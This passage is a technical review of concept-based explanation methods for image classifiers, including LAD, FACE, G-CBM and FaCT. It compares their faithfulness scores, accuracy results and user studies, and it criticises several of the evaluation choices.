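A list of 25 phrases will miss some of what a network detects, and a missed feature can be partly included in the column for a listed phrase. Suppose that, for the four crops in the first example, the list contains "wheel" but not "grass", and CLIP measures wheel perfectly, as 1, 0, 1 and 2. The best single column for the dictionary is then (2, 5/3, 4/3), which is exactly wheel plus two thirds of grass. The fit includes grass because it often occurs with wheels in these crops.

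Crop 2 contains only grass, but LAD would assign it a "wheel" value of 0.51. From this, the final layer would calculate a lawn mower score of 3.5, close to the true score of 3, even though LAD had identified the wrong concept.

Akash and colleagues do not test for this by removing a phrase from the list. They say that LAD recovers a nameable subset of the evidence, whereas FACE may also include directions that nobody can interpret. But when the network uses LAD's rebuilt activations on ImageNet, the fraction of its predicted labels that stay the same is 1.000 to three decimal places. If unnamed features contribute to those predictions, the named concepts probably include some of them.

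The dermoscopy results support the same conclusion. In photographs of skin lesions, concepts such as "irregular shape" were active mainly around the edge of the lesion, although dermatologists look chiefly at the texture inside. The deletion score was only 0.42, which Akash and colleagues attribute to evidence from the interior that remains when the border concepts are removed. If the test runs on rebuilt activations, as in FACE, that evidence must be in other named concepts.

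### How much the words contribute

Akash and colleagues tested LAD on 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34, 364 kinds of scene from Places365 with a ResNet-50, and retinal photographs of four diseases with a DenseNet-121. The table gives the deletion scores, with insertion for ImageNet:

| Method | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet | Places365 | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.880 | 0.954 |
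| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.919 | 0.863 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.828 | 0.850 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.631 | 0.455 |

LAD and FACE each do better in some comparisons, and results were similarly mixed on four further networks. On the compact MobileNetV3-Large, FACE kept only 86 per cent of the labels despite its penalty, while LAD kept 99.9 per cent.

Akash and colleagues report that more concepts make explanations more faithful, because the insertion score rises from 0.941 with 10 concepts to 0.992 with 100. Most of this rise comes from how the score is calculated. If one concept restores every label, FACE's insertion formula gives 0.950 for 10 concepts and 0.995 for 100, so LAD is close to the maximum for every number of concepts.

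In the ablation, Akash and colleagues let the method learn the coefficients as well, which turns it back into ordinary NMF. All labels remained, and insertion fell only to 0.942, but deletion dropped from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language steers the factorisation towards directions that matter for the classifier's predictions. Fixing the coefficients certainly changes which directions the method finds, but it is less clear that the meaning of the words is responsible, since FACE and CRAFT score well without any words. Repeating the test with phrases from an unrelated class, or with smooth random maps in place of CLIP's, would separate the effect of the words' meaning from the effect of fixing the coefficients. Akash and colleagues also did not ask people whether the names fit the highlighted regions.

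They present their attempt on a vision transformer as a negative result. LAD kept 98 per cent of the labels, but deletion scored 0.02, and the map for an elephant's "large ears" covered its whole head. This network classifies images from a separate summary vector, which the test did not change. The label can therefore stay the same after almost any change to the patches, so the 98 per cent is also weak evidence of the reconstruction's quality.

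### Classifying with a graph of concepts

All these methods explain an existing network, and their explanations can be wrong. A classifier built on the concepts, like the variants of ICE, avoids this problem, but it may classify images on a different basis from the network it replaces.

G-CBM, the graph model of Hossain and colleagues, takes this approach. It learns 6 to 16 NMF concepts from overlapping patches and ignores coefficients below a threshold. Training then changes only the attention network and the final layer after it. The table compares the AUC of each original network with that of G-CBM. The first three datasets contain skin lesions, and "ImageNet" here means two classes, ambulances and camper vans.

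| Network | HAM10000 | PH2 | Derm7pt | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.891 → 0.923 | 0.903 → 0.960 | 0.828 → 0.868 | 0.980 → 0.983 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.901 → 0.907 | 0.945 → 0.937 | 0.850 → 0.834 | 0.973 → 0.985 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.912 → 0.892 | 0.943 → 0.913 | 0.901 → 0.830 | 0.980 → 0.956 |

The average gain of 3.7 per cent that Hossain and colleagues report comes from ResNet-50 alone. With DenseNet-201 the results are mixed, and with MobileNet-V2 accuracy falls on every dataset. The largest gain is on PH2, whose test set has only about 30 images. When the researchers used the simplest version of the model on ResNet-50, with a linear classifier in place of the attention network, the AUC fell below the original on all four datasets.

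Removing nodes in order of importance lowered the output faster than removing them at random. On ImageNet the area under the deletion curve was 0.71, against 0.86 for random order. When nodes were added instead, the area was 0.94, against 0.86 for random order. These are useful controls, but they remove or add whole nodes, including the parts of the activations that the concepts don't capture, so they don't test the coefficients alone.

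### Contributions that add up by design

*FaCT* inserts a sparse autoencoder between two layers of the network and passes the reconstructed activations to the later layers in place of the originals. The classifier therefore receives only the information that the autoencoder's concepts retain, which leaves no residual to account for.

The remaining layers must also allow an exact split, which ordinary ReLU layers with biases do not. FaCT therefore uses B-cos networks, in which a unit with weight vector v of length 1 computes

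(v·x) × |cos(x, v)|^(B−1)

and has no bias. For any particular input, this equals a linear calculation with weights scaled by the cosine term. A stack of such layers is therefore also linear for that input, and every class score splits exactly into one contribution per concept. The autoencoder has no biases either, since a bias would add something that belongs to no concept.

FaCT uses the same procedure to trace a concept's activation back to the image. The activation is a sum of contributions from individual pixels, so FaCT can draw a concept attribution map without enlarging a coarse grid. It can also divide the activation of a concept in a late layer among concepts in earlier layers. In one example, a "curve" concept contributes 2.9 per cent of the activation of a "wheel" concept.

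Even an exact split of the output among concepts does not predict how the output would change if a concept were removed. With B = 2, v = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. The effective weights are (0.6, 0), which assign the whole 1.8 to the first entry and nothing to the second. But if the second entry were zero, the output would rise to 3. The contributions describe how the network computed its current output, so an analyst who wants to know what would change it still has to remove concepts and measure the effect.

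### What FaCT costs and how consistent it is

On ImageNet, adding the autoencoder lowers accuracy by less than 3 percentage points across the tested layers of a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer. The baseline is the same B-cos network without the autoencoder, so this figure doesn't include any accuracy lost by using B-cos layers. Each layer has a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, and at most 8 to 64 are active at one position. The extra computation takes less than 0.2 milliseconds per image.

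*FaCT* introduces the C²-score to measure whether a concept responds to similar things in different photographs. A separate network, DINOv2, produces a feature vector for every pixel. For each photograph, the score averages these vectors, weighted by the concept's attribution map. It then takes the cosine similarity between the averages from different photographs, giving more weight to photographs where the concept is strong, and subtracts the result for random maps. Unlike earlier measures, the score doesn't need hand-drawn outlines of parts, which don't exist for concepts such as a ship's mast.

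At the second-to-last block of DenseNet-121, FaCT's concepts scored 0.39 and the network's single channels 0.11. On photographs of birds, the concepts scored 0.58 and the channels 0.32 at the last block of a ResNet-34, and accuracy fell by less than 1 point. The ranking of concepts by C²-score also correlated with people's ratings, at above 0.4 for 33 of 38 participants.

*FaCT* also reports higher consistency than CRAFT, but the comparison is unfair because the random maps' score is subtracted from each result. Random maps score almost zero when the photographs come from all classes, but 0.40 when they come from one class, because photographs of the same class resemble one another. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, a concept that CRAFT finds within one class can score at most 0.6, while one of FaCT's shared concepts can approach 1. The score also relies on DINOv2's features, so a concept that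 FaCT's network uses reliably would score lower if DINOv2 does not represent it.

### What 38 people made of the concepts

In the user study, 38 volunteers rated 46 concepts each on a scale from 1 to 5 for how interpretable and consistent they seemed. The concepts came from an early and a late layer of DenseNet-121, and each was shown as the ten photographs that activated it most strongly. People rated FaCT's concepts far above single B-cos channels at both layers. Single channels are a weak baseline, since a channel often mixes several things, and the study did not include CRAFT or any other factorisation. The volunteers also only rated the concepts and did not have to use them in a task. In the study of ICE, people's confidence was almost unrelated to whether they could match a concept correctly.

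Some people also rated each of FaCT's concepts with its attribution maps, and others rated it without them. The maps raised the ratings by about half a point for early layers, and helped most with simple patterns such as a curve or a plain background, which are hard to spot in a whole photograph. *FaCT* plots this effect for concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without maps. Concepts chosen for low ratings would tend to score higher with a second group of people even without maps, so the true benefit may be smaller.

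To test FaCT's contributions, the researchers deleted concepts in order of importance. Class scores and accuracy fell faster when concepts were ranked by these contributions than by gradients or Sobol indices. However, the Sobol estimates were rough because they used only 4 starting masks, compared with CRAFT's 32. There were so many concepts that even 4 masks required more than 32,000 runs per image.

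At early layers, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions. The cause was a handful of concepts that are active in every photograph and probably represent the average activation, which the autoencoder would normally store in its bias. These concepts contribute to every decision but don't explain why one image differs from another. When the researchers protected them from deletion, the sudden collapse disappeared, and FaCT's ranking was still the best.

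A dictionary shared by all classes can also show which concepts two confused classes have in common. FaCT misclassified a photograph of basketball as volleyball, and the concepts "ball", "jersey" and "limbs" contributed to both class scores. CRAFT learns concepts separately for each class, so it found one floor concept for basketball and another for volleyball, with no way to tell that they were the same.
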